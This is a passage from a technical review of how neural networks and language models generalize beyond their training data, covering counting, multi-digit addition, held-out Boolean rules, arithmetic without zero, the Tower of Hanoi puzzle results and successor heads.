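To recognize an odd number of 1s, a recurrent network needs to remember one bit and flip it at every 1. The best simple recurrent network did this perfectly, so suitable weights exist and gradient descent can reach them. But the average was 71%, so it often doesn't. Transformers did well on tasks where changing one symbol rarely changes the answer, such as recognizing strings with more 1s than 0s, and badly on tasks where every symbol matters.

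The 92% for binary sums is weak evidence that the networks learned the arithmetic. The two recurrent networks made mistakes only on strings that had the right format but the wrong answer. A network that checked the format and ignored the arithmetic would make the same kind of mistake.

*What they do when in doubt* (2020) reports that LSTMs learned to count perfectly from a single training example. An LSTM's memory can act as a counter, so counting is a natural way for it to continue a pattern. Chang and Bisk describe the networks in their bracket experiment only as recurrent networks, so their bracket result may not hold for LSTMs.

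### A carry worked by hand

Adding two long numbers also repeats one step, once for each column. Here it is for 2,746 + 1,258:

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 6 + 8 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Tens | 4 + 5 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 7 + 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | 2 + 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The answer is 4,004. If the 8 were a 3, the ones column would produce no carry and the answer would be 3,999, with all four digits different. *Rational Transductors* (2026) describes the carry as a single remembered bit. Two digits that add up to more than 9 set it to 1, two that add up to less than 9 set it to 0, and two that add up to exactly 9 leave it as it was. Unlike bracket depth, the carry is always 0 or 1, however long the numbers are.

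Language models usually write an answer from left to right, which is harder because the first digit of 4,004 depends on every column to its right. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) found that in five-digit addition the loss falls more slowly for the higher digits, because they depend on carries from the lower ones. Writing the answer in reverse makes each digit depend only on its own column and the carry from the column before.

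### Adding without carrying

A network may add numbers without carrying digits. Maltoni and Ferrara (2024), in *Arithmetic with language models*, trained a small transformer on three quarters of the 16,384 sums of two binary numbers from 0 to 127. It also got the remaining sums right in fewer than 50 epochs. It wrote the digits of each answer in reverse order, and took much longer to learn when it wrote them in the normal order.

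Memorization doesn't explain this. When Maltoni and Ferrara replaced the answers with random digits, the network learned only 87.8% of its training examples in 1,000 epochs. They suggest the network calculates in three stages: it encodes each string of digits as a value, combines the values by regression (fitting a smooth function, as in the experiments with plain numbers), and decodes the result into digits.

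Maltoni and Ferrara tested this idea by leaving two blocks of 4,096 sums out of training. One block contained the sums whose digits were most similar to those of a chosen pair, and the network scored 100% on it. The other contained every sum of two numbers between 32 and 95, and the network scored 93.7% on it. They argue that a gap in the values hurts more because the network calculates with values.

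However, the numbers from 32 to 95 are exactly those whose seven-digit binary form starts with 01 or 10, so leaving out their sums removes four of the 16 possible combinations of leading digit pairs. A network that worked with digits but looked at two columns at once could have had the same trouble. Regression should also handle this gap well, because addition is linear and training examples surround the gap.

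The other main evidence comes from altering the network. Maltoni and Ferrara found that a weighted sum of the activities in a middle layer predicts the correct answer with a typical error of 0.28. Removing the directions that carry this information reduced accuracy from 100% to 0.13%, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. The network clearly depends on this information but may not store it as a value. A binary number's value is a weighted sum of its digits, so a layer that stored each digit separately could allow the same prediction.

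Even if Maltoni and Ferrara are right about numbers up to 127, the method would not work for much longer numbers. To get the last digit of a 100-digit sum right, the network would have to represent the sum's value to about one part in 10¹⁰⁰. They did not test longer numbers; every input had exactly seven digits.

### Sums with hundreds of digits

A transformer that adds column by column has to find the two digits in each column. In a sum of two 20-digit numbers separated by a plus sign, those digits are 21 positions apart. With 100-digit numbers, they are 101 positions apart, so a network that has learned to look 21 positions back finds the wrong digit.

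Several groups addressed this problem in 2024. McLeish and colleagues' Abacus embeddings give each digit a code for its place within its own number, so the hundreds digits of both numbers share a code. Zhou and colleagues marked each digit's place with an index hint and combined these hints with different position codes. Duan and colleagues built a fixed pattern into the attention weights. *Position as Probability* (2025) reports these groups' results in a survey of such methods. The table adds two results from *Rational Transductors*, which extends a transformer with a recurrent part that tracks a state.

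| Method | Longest numbers in training | Length in test | Sums correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abacus embeddings | 20 digits | 100 digits | 97.9% |
| Index hints with a learned distance code (FIRE) | 40 digits | 100 digits | 99% |
| Index hints with a rotary code | 40 digits | 100 digits | 0% |
| Fixed attention pattern | 6 digits | 50 digits | 100% |
| Standard transformer | 40 digits | 100 digits | 0% |
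| Transformer with a recurrent state | 40 digits | 1,000 digits | 100% |

The results depend heavily on details such as the position code. With the same index hints, one code led to almost perfect accuracy and another to complete failure. The 1,000-digit result involves by far the longest numbers, but it may not be comparable with the others. *Rational Transductors* describes the task as adding "digit-by-digit" and uses no position codes. If the network receives the two digits of each column together, it doesn't have to find matching digits and only has to learn the carry. In that case the result is better evidence about recurrence than about attention.

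Very long sums also require the repeated step to be extremely accurate. If mistakes in different digits are independent, getting 97.9% of 100-digit sums right means getting about 99.98% of individual digits right. With the same accuracy per digit, only about 81% of 1,000-digit sums would be right. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) found that longer training was associated with lower training loss and better results on longer inputs, in binary and decimal addition. This fits the idea that small errors in the step matter more the more times it is repeated.

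A network that repeats a step must also stop at the right time. In column addition, the end of the input can signal when to stop. Looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, have no such signal unless the designer supplies one. *Position as Probability* reports that one looped transformer added perfectly when it ran for the predetermined number of repetitions, but its accuracy dropped to 0 with fewer or more. Chang and Bisk describe a similar failure in an earlier system for sorting lists. Its method for lists of 20 items still worked on lists of 60, but beyond that the pointer that determined when to stop began to move incorrectly.

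## Applying a rule or a symbol that was left out of training

In the counting and addition tests, the networks had usually practised every step in training and had to repeat the steps more times. Other researchers keep the size of the input fixed and leave part of the rule out of training, such as one row of its table or every problem in which a particular digit is added. The network can still learn the rest of the rule, so these tests show what it outputs for the missing cases.

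### The lowest-degree rule that fits

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied this with Boolean functions, whose inputs take only two values, here +1 and −1. They withheld a region of the inputs, trained networks on the rest until the fit was nearly perfect, and then worked out which of the many functions that fit the data each network had learned.

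There is exactly one way to write such a function as a sum of products of different inputs, each with its own coefficient. The function's degree is the number of inputs in the longest product. Take a vote among three people, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. The majority is

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) / 2

which has degree 3. Now suppose person 1 votes yes in every training example. Since x₁ is always 1, this function of degree 2 fits equally well:

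(1 + x₂ + x₃ − x₂x₃) / 2

The two functions can differ only when person 1 votes no.

| x₂ | x₃ | Majority when x₁ = 1 (training) | Majority when x₁ = −1 | Degree-2 function when x₁ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The degree-2 function ignores person 1, so it is wrong whenever the other two disagree. Abbe and colleagues found that several kinds of network learn the lowest-degree function that fits, or something close to it. (Where two functions have the same degree, they prefer the one with smaller squared coefficients on its longest products.)

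Marcus's even numbers also had a frozen bit, but it was 0, so its weights stayed untrained. A bit frozen at +1 is active in every example. Without a hidden layer, its weight and the constant would each learn half of the bit's contribution to the output, as they would with the flipped code in the copying task. Abbe and colleagues prove that in a two-layer linear network with small starting weights, the last layer's constant learns almost all of that contribution. This is because the constant changes quickly from the start, while the frozen bit acts through other weights that are still close to 0.

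The same preference can produce errors even when no bit is frozen. XOR (exclusive or) gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. If +1 stands for 0 and −1 stands for 1, the XOR of two bits is their product, x₁x₂. If the entry for (−1, −1) is left out of training, the function x₁ + x₂ − 1 fits the other three entries and has degree 1 instead of 2. It gives −3 for the missing entry, where the correct answer is +1.

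Each bit was often −1 in training, so the missing entry is inside Marcus's training space and no weight is untrained. Abbe and colleagues nevertheless found that a transformer learned almost exactly x₁ + x₂ − 1 when the input contained 13 further bits that had no effect on the answer. A multilayer perceptron with four hidden layers learned a mixture:

a · x₁x₂ + (1 − a)(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

For the missing entry, this equals 4a − 3, which has the correct sign only if a is above 0.75. Higher learning rates increased a, but it stayed below 0.5 at every rate tested.

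The preference for products of fewer inputs can be explained for one simple type of network, in which the hidden weights keep their random values and only the output weights are trained. Each hidden unit adds up all the inputs with small weights, so it responds mainly to single inputs and only weakly to products of them. With d inputs, building a product of k of them takes squared output weights of the order of dᵏ. If there are 15 inputs, each further factor makes the required squared weights roughly 15 times as large. Gradient descent that starts with output weights of 0 finds the fit with the smallest weights, so it uses shorter products when they fit the data. For transformers, the evidence for this preference is experimental.

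The preference would also explain some failures on longer inputs. When bits are written as 1 and −1, parity, the XOR of a whole string, is the product of all its bits. If no training string contains more than r bits set to −1, some function of degree r or less always fits the training data. Abbe and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron on 15-bit parity and found that the lower they set r, the less of the full product the network learned.

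### When the preference weakens

The theorem for random hidden units assumes that the answer depends on only a few of many inputs. Irrelevant inputs also affected the results of some experiments. With one bit frozen during training, a transformer trained on four-bit parity learned almost the true function if those four bits were the whole input. When a few irrelevant bits were added, it learned the lowest-degree function instead. On two-bit XOR with one missing entry, however, the transformer tended to learn the low-degree function even with hardly any irrelevant bits.

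What the network learns also depends on its activation function. Random ReLU units express products of three bits so weakly that the network does not favor products of three factors over products of four. Abbe and colleagues froze x₀ and trained such a network on x₀x₁x₂ + x₀x₃x₄x₅. It replaced x₀x₁x₂ with x₁x₂, but gave equal coefficients to x₃x₄x₅ and x₀x₃x₄x₅.

In a transformer where each position can attend only to earlier ones, the effect depended on where the relevant bits were. When a network without position codes was trained on x₀x₁ with x₀ frozen at 1, the average learned function was 0.45x₁ + 0.55x₀x₁. When x₀ is −1, this equals −0.1x₁, which has the correct sign but is close to 0. For most other placements, the network learned almost nothing but the low-degree function.

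*On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) extends the mathematics beyond Boolean functions and bounds the size of the terms above the lowest possible degree. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) uses four of Abbe and colleagues' tasks to test whether transformers keep the products in the true rule. In one of them, x₀x₁x₂ is 1 in every training example, so x₀x₁ always equals x₂, and each product of two of these bits can be replaced by the third. In the withheld half, x₀x₁ equals −x₂, so a function that makes these replacements gives every answer the wrong sign.

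### An XOR rule with a hidden pattern

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, reports that transformers can correctly fill in a missing entry of an XOR rule. The transformer predicts a cellular automaton, a row of 101 cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once according to the same local rule. The ends of the row are joined. Each new value is the XOR of a cell and its two neighbours, so the rule has eight entries, one for each pattern from 000 to 111. Gray picks one pattern and leaves every cell with that pattern out of the loss, so the network is never directly corrected on its output for those cells.

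Suppose the hidden pattern is 110, whose correct output is 0. A method that predicts from similar examples would use the other seven entries.

| Cells that differ from 110 | Patterns | Output |
|---|---|---|
| One | 010, 100, 111 | 1 |
| Two | 000, 011, 101 | 0 |
| Three | 001 | 1 |

If closer patterns count at least as much as distant ones, the three closest patterns, all labelled 1, at least cancel the three labelled 0, and the last pattern is also labelled 1. Similarity therefore never favours the correct answer, 0. Gray proves related results for several standard methods. The preference for low-degree functions also leads to the wrong answer. With bits coded as ±1, the lowest-degree function that fits seven entries of a three-bit XOR gives −7 times the correct value for the eighth.

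However, the network has to predict four consecutive steps, and the hidden output affects later cells. Suppose part of the row is 0 1 1 0 0. After one step, the three middle cells are 0, u and 1, where u is the hidden output for 110. After the second step, the centre cell is 1 if u was 0 (pattern 001) and 0 if u was 1 (pattern 011). The training data give the centre cell's correct value after the second step as 1, so u must be 0. Gray confirmed with an equation solver that two steps always determine a row's hidden outputs and one step never does.

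In the main experiments, the network's predicted probabilities become its input for the next step, so an error at the second step can produce a correction at the first. Gray also tried rounding the predictions to 0 or 1 before feeding them back, and training on a single step. A run counts as successful if it gets at least 70% of the hidden cells right.

| Rule | Training | Average accuracy on hidden cells | Successful runs |
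|---|---|---|---|
| Three-cell XOR, each pattern hidden in turn | probabilities fed back, 50 epochs | 10.6% | 8 of 80 |
| Three-cell XOR, the six patterns that had never succeeded | probabilities fed back, 220 epochs | 71.5% | 47 of 60 |
| Five-cell rule, 8 of 32 patterns hidden | probabilities fed back | 96.7% | 10 of 10 |
| Five-cell rule, 8 of 32 patterns hidden | rounded predictions fed back | 65.5% | 1 of 10 |
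| Five-cell rule, 8 of 32 patterns hidden | one step only | 63.1% | 0 of 10 |

The comparison of training methods used the five-cell rule, which combines XOR with AND and OR. Gray's proof does not apply to this rule, and always giving the most common hidden output would score 62.5%. For pure XOR, success varied greatly with the pattern. In the longer runs, networks succeeded every time on four patterns, but in three of ten runs on 000 and four of ten on 111.

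Given the average of 10.6%, the 72 unsuccessful short runs scored at most 4% on average, so they were consistently wrong, as both similarity and the low-degree preference predict. In training on pure XOR, accuracy on the hidden pattern stayed near 0% until the network got about 85% of the visible cells right. It then rose sharply in the runs that succeeded. Gray suggests that before that point, the predictions are too noisy for a wrong output for the hidden pattern to cause a detectable error later.

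The result is compatible with Abbe and colleagues' findings, because the low-degree preference selects among functions that fit the training data. A network trained on one step can fit all the visible cells and still have the wrong output for 110. When the network is trained on two steps, that wrong output causes errors on visible cells.

Gray's title claims more than the evidence supports. The networks trained on seven of the eight entries and on the consequences of the eighth, so the rule was largely present in the data. The experiment still refutes the claim that a transformer can only average over similar examples. Gray analysed two pure-XOR networks in detail, both with perfect scores. In both, the answer could be read from the activities after the second layer but not after the first, which is consistent with a network that combines the three cells.

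The success probably came more from the training method than from the transformer. A convolutional network scored 100% on the five-cell rule. Even a table of eight adjustable numbers would probably learn the missing entry if training fed its outputs back in the same way. The similarity methods in Gray's comparison predicted each later cell directly from the starting row, so they had no such feedback.

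### A held-out pair of operations

Gray's second experiment uses seven operations on whole numbers from 0 to 63, such as XOR, AND and shifting the binary digits one place. The network receives five numbers, for example 5, 3, 2, 6 and 9. It has to find two operations that turn 5, 3 and 2 into 6, and then apply the second one to 6 and 9. Here the only solution is XOR followed by OR, because 5 XOR 3 is 6 and 6 OR 2 is 6. The network should write "5 XOR 3 = 6" and then "6 OR 9 = 15".

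Each network trained on 48 of the 49 ordered pairs of operations. On the missing pair, the networks' accuracy ranged from about 9% to 73% and averaged 41.8%, while a kernel machine averaged 4.3%. For the four pairs that Gray examined closely, training only on the names of the operations, without the intermediate results, lowered accuracy, usually by more than half.

This is a weaker test of an unseen rule than the automaton task, because both operations in the missing pair appeared in training with other partners. Gray also tried a method that works out a table for each operation from the training examples and then checks all the pairs. It scored between 99% and 100% on the seven missing pairs for which Gray reports results. The training data therefore contained almost all the information needed, but the transformer used only part of it.

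### Arithmetic without zero

Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, left out the number zero, rather than a pattern or a pair, when training a language model on arithmetic, and tested whether the model could still handle zero correctly. The training set had 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each combining two to four single-digit numbers from 1 to 9, such as "2−1+4+5=10". The symbol 0 occurred only as the last digit of answers like 10 and 20. In the test problems, zero was one of the numbers to add or subtract, or was the whole answer, as in "3−3=0".

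The main models had the design and size of GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights. One started from random weights. Zeng and colleagues first trained another on web text from which they had removed mathematical symbols and most numerals, converting many numbers into words. They first trained a third on the same amount of unfiltered text. A much smaller transformer also started from random weights. All the models learned the arithmetic without zero, but none improved on problems involving zero during 50,000 training steps.

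Two language models with a billion weights each also failed. Both had already been trained on ordinary arithmetic, so Zeng and colleagues replaced all the digits and signs with new symbols. The task therefore tested whether the models could work out what an unfamiliar symbol means, so their failure doesn't show that they lacked a concept of zero.

A person might work out the meaning of 0 from the sequence 10, 11, 12, but only by assuming that a digit has the same value alone as it has at the end of a longer number. That assumption isn't trivial. Zeng and colleagues recount that the Babylonians had a sign to distinguish 3601 from 61 in base 60 but did not treat it as a number. The networks' training data also used 0 only as a digit, never as a number to add, so a network could treat 0 as 4 when adding it without making any training errors.

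That is close to what happened. For each digit they left out of training, Zeng and colleagues examined the errors of one network. When it gave a wrong answer to a problem containing that digit, they checked whether replacing the digit with another value would explain the answer.

| Digit left out | Most common output where it was the correct answer | Values that best explain errors when it was added or subtracted |
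|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 (59% of errors) | 4 (41%) and 5 (35%) |
| 5 | 6 (52%) | 6 (80%) |
| 7 | 8 (51%) | 6 (89%) |
| 9 | 8 (66%) | 6 (53%) and 5 (37%) |

The hardest digits included 0, 9 and 1, although Zeng and colleagues describe zero as a special case in their introduction. Digits in the middle of the range were the easiest. In base 8, the hardest were 0, 7 and 1. They suggest that the networks can interpolate between neighbouring digits but cannot extrapolate past the end of the range. In support of this, they found that a middle digit's learned vector was similar to those of more digits than an end digit's was.

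The errors for 5 and 7 are surprisingly small, given that the networks had never added these digits. Like zero, they still appeared at the end of answers such as 15 and 17. The original GPT-2 uses the same vector for a symbol in the input and in the output. If these networks do too, learning when to write 7 could have moved its vector toward those of 6 and 8, which would also affect how the network adds it. The one-hot successor network had no shared vector linking input 47 to output 47.

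A few examples of zero helped a lot. With 64 among the 10,000 training problems, the model that had trained on filtered text got more than 60% of the zero problems right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. It needed on average 48.5% fewer examples than the model that started from random weights to reach the same accuracy (95% confidence interval: 41.2% to 55.9%).

Zeng and colleagues take the saving as evidence that language can support mathematical discovery, as some psychologists believe it does in children. Their experiment shows that earlier training on text helps, but not that language is the reason. They didn't compare training on text with training on anything else, and even the filtered text contained number words. The saving also applies only to learning from examples of zero, because neither model learned to use zero without them.

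### When the training loss exposes the error

These experiments differ in whether a wrong answer for the missing rule or symbol raises the training loss. In Gray's four-step task, a wrong output for 110 causes errors on visible cells, so gradient descent can correct it. But a network that computes −3 for the missing XOR entry or treats 0 as 4 in addition has the same training loss as one that gets them right, so training longer on the same examples does not push it toward the right answer.

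A network may still fail even when its errors are visible. When Gray rounded the predictions in the five-cell task, the data still contained the consequences of the hidden patterns, but the rounding made errors harder to trace to their cause, so only one run in ten succeeded.

Researchers can also expose the error by adding an assumption to the loss. In another task from Abbe and colleagues, 15 bits form a circle, and the answer is the sum of the products of every three neighbouring bits. Training excluded inputs whose first three bits were all −1. The lowest-degree fit has an average squared error of 8 over all inputs, and the transformer's error was 8.14. Abbe and colleagues then penalized the transformer for changing its answer when they shuffled the bits of random inputs. Some of these inputs came from the excluded region, without their correct answers, and shuffling usually moved them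 into the region covered by the training examples. The error fell to 0.95, even though the assumption that the order of the bits doesn't matter was only partly right. Rotating the circle leaves the correct answer unchanged, but most other shuffles can change it.

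## What small-network failures show about large language models

Both billion-weight language models in Zeng and colleagues' experiment had already learned ordinary arithmetic, but neither could work out how to use an unfamiliar symbol for zero. Gary Marcus expects failures like this. In 2025, he argued in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that large language models (LLMs) have the same limit as the multilayer perceptrons he tested in 1998, which he calls their ancestors. He thinks various kinds of neural networks generalize within the distribution of their training data but tend to break down outside it.

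There are good reasons to take this inference seriously. Like the small networks, language models learn by gradient descent. They produce each token (a word, part of a word or symbol) using a softmax over a fixed vocabulary. Each token also has its own input weights, so the input is effectively one-hot. Training on more text updates more of these weights, but the learning procedure stays the same. If Marcus is right, a language model has the same kind of gaps as the copying network, but they are harder to find.

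This reasoning needs support from tests on language models themselves. Marcus relies mainly on a paper by researchers at Apple.

### Moving more disks

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave four puzzles to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. One of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, requires moving a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length without changing the rules. The puzzle therefore resembles the counting and addition tests, in which networks had to repeat a familiar step more often than in training.

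The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and the researchers analysed 25 answers per model for each puzzle and size. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary versions of the models did at least as well as the reasoning versions. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, but accuracy fell to almost zero for all the models on large ones. Claude was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks. As Marcus reads the results, it scored below 80% with seven and almost never succeeded with eight. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before.

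A constant error rate per move would not produce such a sharp drop. The last column shows the accuracy we would expect if Claude had the same chance of getting every move right, and that chance gave 80% accuracy at seven disks.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed, at 10 per move | Accuracy with a steady rate of slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 95% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 80% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 64% |
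| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 17% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 0.1% |

Even if accuracy at seven disks had been only 50%, the same calculation would give 25% at eight. Shojaee and colleagues also found that Claude's first error came at around move 100 with ten disks but before move 50 with twelve. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest twelve-disk solution are exactly the ten-disk solution, so a model that followed the method should not go wrong earlier with twelve disks.

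*BeyondBench* (2025) describes such a failure in Qwen3-4B, a small model given a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The model made 22 correct moves, then tried to put disk 5 on a peg that held the smaller disk 3. It kept listing invalid moves and wrote at move 63 that all the disks had arrived. Solving the puzzle takes at least 127 moves with seven disks and 63 with six, so the model may have been following the outline of a smaller, more familiar case.

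### Objections to the puzzle results

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) blames the models' failures on the design of the tests. (Lawsen credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) One objection concerns River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross a river under certain restrictions. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but Shojaee and colleagues still counted the models' answers as failures, so those results are not evidence of poor reasoning. However, Claude also failed with three pairs, a version that can be solved in 11 moves, and it usually went wrong by about move 4.

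Lawsen also argues that the models ran out of room or chose to stop. One model wrote that it would stop there to avoid making its answer too long. But at Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, Claude's limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for twelve disks, and the collapse came at about eight. Lawsen acknowledges the gap and suggests that models misjudge how much they can write. This could explain unfinished lists of moves, but not wrong moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which re-examines two of the puzzles, describes the reported failures as broken rules, repeated positions and invalid sequences.

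Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise figure, but the result is believable. It is less relevant than it seems, because the web is full of such programs and the original test required the models to carry out a general method, not just reproduce one.

Marcus also concedes that many people fail with eight disks. He replies that people invented computers to do such work reliably, and that a machine with gigabytes of memory should manage it. That may be a fair standard for a useful machine, but it doesn't support the argument from 1998, because a person who understands the rule can still lose track of the disks. Failing at eight disks therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the rule.

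Nobody outside the companies knows which solutions the models saw in training. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, and that this is why the models did so badly on them. This is plausible, but they could not check it. The models also date from early 2025 or before. Two commenters on Marcus's post reported that other models had solved the Tower of Hanoi with eight or nine disks for them, and one wondered whether the developer had adjusted the model for that puzzle after the publicity.

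### Small transformers trained from scratch

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* avoids the problem of unknown training data by using artificial data. The researchers trained transformers with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights on two operations. One, R, moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other, S, moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models had to apply two operations in a row and write out the result of each. (A chain of thought is a written series of steps like this.)

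On familiar pairs of operations, they got 100% of the answers exactly right. The table shows what happened on new pairs.

| Pairs in training | Pair in test | Correct working | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR, RS, SR | SS | 100% | 0.01% |
| RS, SR, SS | RR | 100% | 0.01% |
| RS | SR | 0% | 100% |
| SR | RS | 0% | 100% |

The training pairs suggest an explanation for the first two rows. For the first row, whenever S came first in training, R came next, so a network that has learned this pattern will do the first S correctly and then apply R. In the second row, applying R twice should return the original word, because two shifts of 13 add up to the alphabet's 26 letters, but no training example had R followed by R.

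In the last two rows, the right answers are partly luck, because APPLE becomes CCYRN whether R or S comes first. A network that always used the order it had learned would write the wrong intermediate word but still finish with the right one, so it would seem to have generalized if we checked only the final answer.

The paper attributes these failures to the distance between the training and test distributions, rather than to the model's architecture or size. It supports this with a bound:

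test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data

B is the largest possible loss, and Δ measures how much the two distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. If the test contains only new pairs of operations, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B. Since no loss can exceed B, the bound then gives no information about how well the model will do. The same is true of the binary copying task, where the even training numbers and the odd test numbers do not overlap. Yet four of Mitchell and colleagues' five networks succeeded on the odd numbers because of how they were built or how their input was encoded. So the difference between training and test data can't fully explain why networks fail on new inputs.

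Such models are also doubtful stand-ins for models trained on ordinary text. In another test, models trained only on four-letter strings failed on strings of three and five letters, adding or dropping letters to produce four. Nothing in their training indicated that strings could have other lengths, whereas ordinary text contains words and lists of many lengths.

The researchers repeated their tests on two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and found similar trends, which answers part of the objection. However, these models gave random answers to the artificial tasks until the researchers fine-tuned them, or trained them further on a small set of examples. Their knowledge of the task therefore came mostly from narrow data, as it did for the small models. The researchers also acknowledge that artificial strings lack the variety of natural language and that nobody can measure Δ for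 commercial models whose training data are secret.

One of its results is encouraging for language models. A model quickly learned the missing pairs when a small share of them, about 1.5 examples in 10,000, was added to the fine-tuning data. If gaps close this easily, training on a very large and varied collection of text should close many of them.

### How a language model adds one

Researchers have also looked for the successor function inside language models. A transformer layer contains several attention heads, each of which reads some of the tokens so far and adds its output to the network's activities. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) reports heads that increase the probability of "Tuesday" when they read "Monday", of "February" when they read "January", and of "2" when they read "1".

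Gould and colleagues tested each attention head on eight kinds of ordered sequence, including the numbers from 1 to 200, number words, days, months and letters. A head passes the test for a token if it scores the next item higher than every other item in the same sequence. They counted heads that passed for more than half of the tokens as successor heads, and found them in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion weights.

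The vectors that these heads read seem to store an item's place in its sequence separately from the kind of sequence. In Pythia-1.4B, they store the last digit as part of that place, so the tokens "2", "32", "172", "twelve", "second" and "February" all share the feature for 2. When Gould and colleagues took the vector for "fifth", subtracted the feature for 5 and added the one for 7, the head favoured "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. They usually failed when the new digit was smaller, because the head is biased toward larger numbers, and they didn't work for days or letters.

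The one-hot successor network never developed anything like this. Each number appeared in only one training pair as an input and one as an answer, so nothing in the data indicated that 37, 47 and 57 should share a feature. In ordinary text, "47" appears in prices, dates and page numbers as well as in lists, which probably gives a language model enough evidence to group it with other numbers.

Still, the training text contained the numbers, days and months, often in order. The successor heads are good evidence that language models learn a shared operation, but not that the operation would work on a number withheld from training. The closest test used Roman numerals. Gould and colleagues trained a method for reading off an item's place, leaving Roman numerals out of the method's training data. It gave the right place for II, VIII and others, and failed only on I, V and X, which are also letters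 of the alphabet. But the language model had presumably seen Roman numerals in training. The head also didn't always give the right successor for the researchers' recombined vectors.

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, chose a rule that is much rarer in text. Their prompts listed false sums such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and the model had to complete 3+3. Its weights didn't change, so it had to infer the extra "+1" from the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. The right answer never appeared among the example answers, so the model could not copy it. All six models tested, with 7 to 14 billion weights, did better with more examples. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight.

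In Gemma-2 9B, researchers traced the "+1" in an altered addition rule to a small group of attention heads. Given sixteen examples of the rule, the model got 86% of the answers right. The researchers replaced the output of six heads with what those heads produce when the examples are ordinary sums. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the output of six random heads made little difference.

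In their explanation, the early layers first compute the ordinary answer. At each example, some heads detect that the answer in the prompt differs from the expected one. The six heads then carry this difference over to the new sum, each contributing only part of the rule. For an ordinary answer x, one head makes x + 1 more likely, another makes all the digits above x more likely, and others make x or x − 1 less likely. Together with three weaker heads, their effects add up to "+1".

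The same six heads also matter when the expected answer is off by two, when a code shifts each letter forward by two, and when the model has to choose the letter after the correct one in a multiple-choice question. They also help with addition in base 8, though the model did badly at it. For example, 13 + 35 is 48 in base 10 but 50 in base 8, so both digits of the base-10 answer need changing. The model changed both digits in only 16% of such cases, and it succeeded in 14% of cases where only the last digit needed changing. It seems to have learned how to shift an answer without learning to tell when a shift is needed.

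The experiment is a counterexample to the idea that a network trained by gradient descent can only repeat the input-output pairs it has seen. Ye and colleagues don't claim that these heads can apply every rule, and their account of the heads' connections is incomplete. The sums used familiar digits with a new rule, so in the terms Marcus used in 1998, they are inside the training space.

### Tokens that training hardly touched

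Language models can also have inputs outside that space. Developers fix a model's vocabulary before training and may build it from a different collection of text, so it can contain tokens that hardly ever occur in the training data. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) presents a way to find these undertrained tokens automatically. Its title alludes to "SolidGoldMagikarp", the subject of a 2023 blog post by Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins.

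A token that never occurs in the training data should end up like a held-out number in the one-hot successor network, with untrained input weights and an output that training keeps lowering. If two such tokens have similar probabilities, training changes their output weights in almost the same way. After enough steps, those weights should look alike, so researchers can search for this similarity to find such tokens.

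In a model that uses the same vector for a token's input and output, as GPT-2 does, the two tokens should also become hard to tell apart when they appear in a prompt. If asked to repeat one of them, the model would have little information about which one it had read, and training would have made both unlikely as answers. The one-hot network has the same problem with 47 and 72.

So the mechanism from the small networks can also occur in large ones, but it affects few inputs in practice. Text that hardly occurs in training is usually rare in use as well, and a developer who finds an undertrained token can remove it and spell the same text with smaller, well-trained ones. An ordinary question contains no undertrained tokens, so if a language model gets it wrong, the cause must be something else.

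### Familiar words and unstable answers

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary question. Alice has some brothers and sisters, and the model must say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. The researchers changed only the two numbers, which were never above 7, and asked each version at least 30 times.

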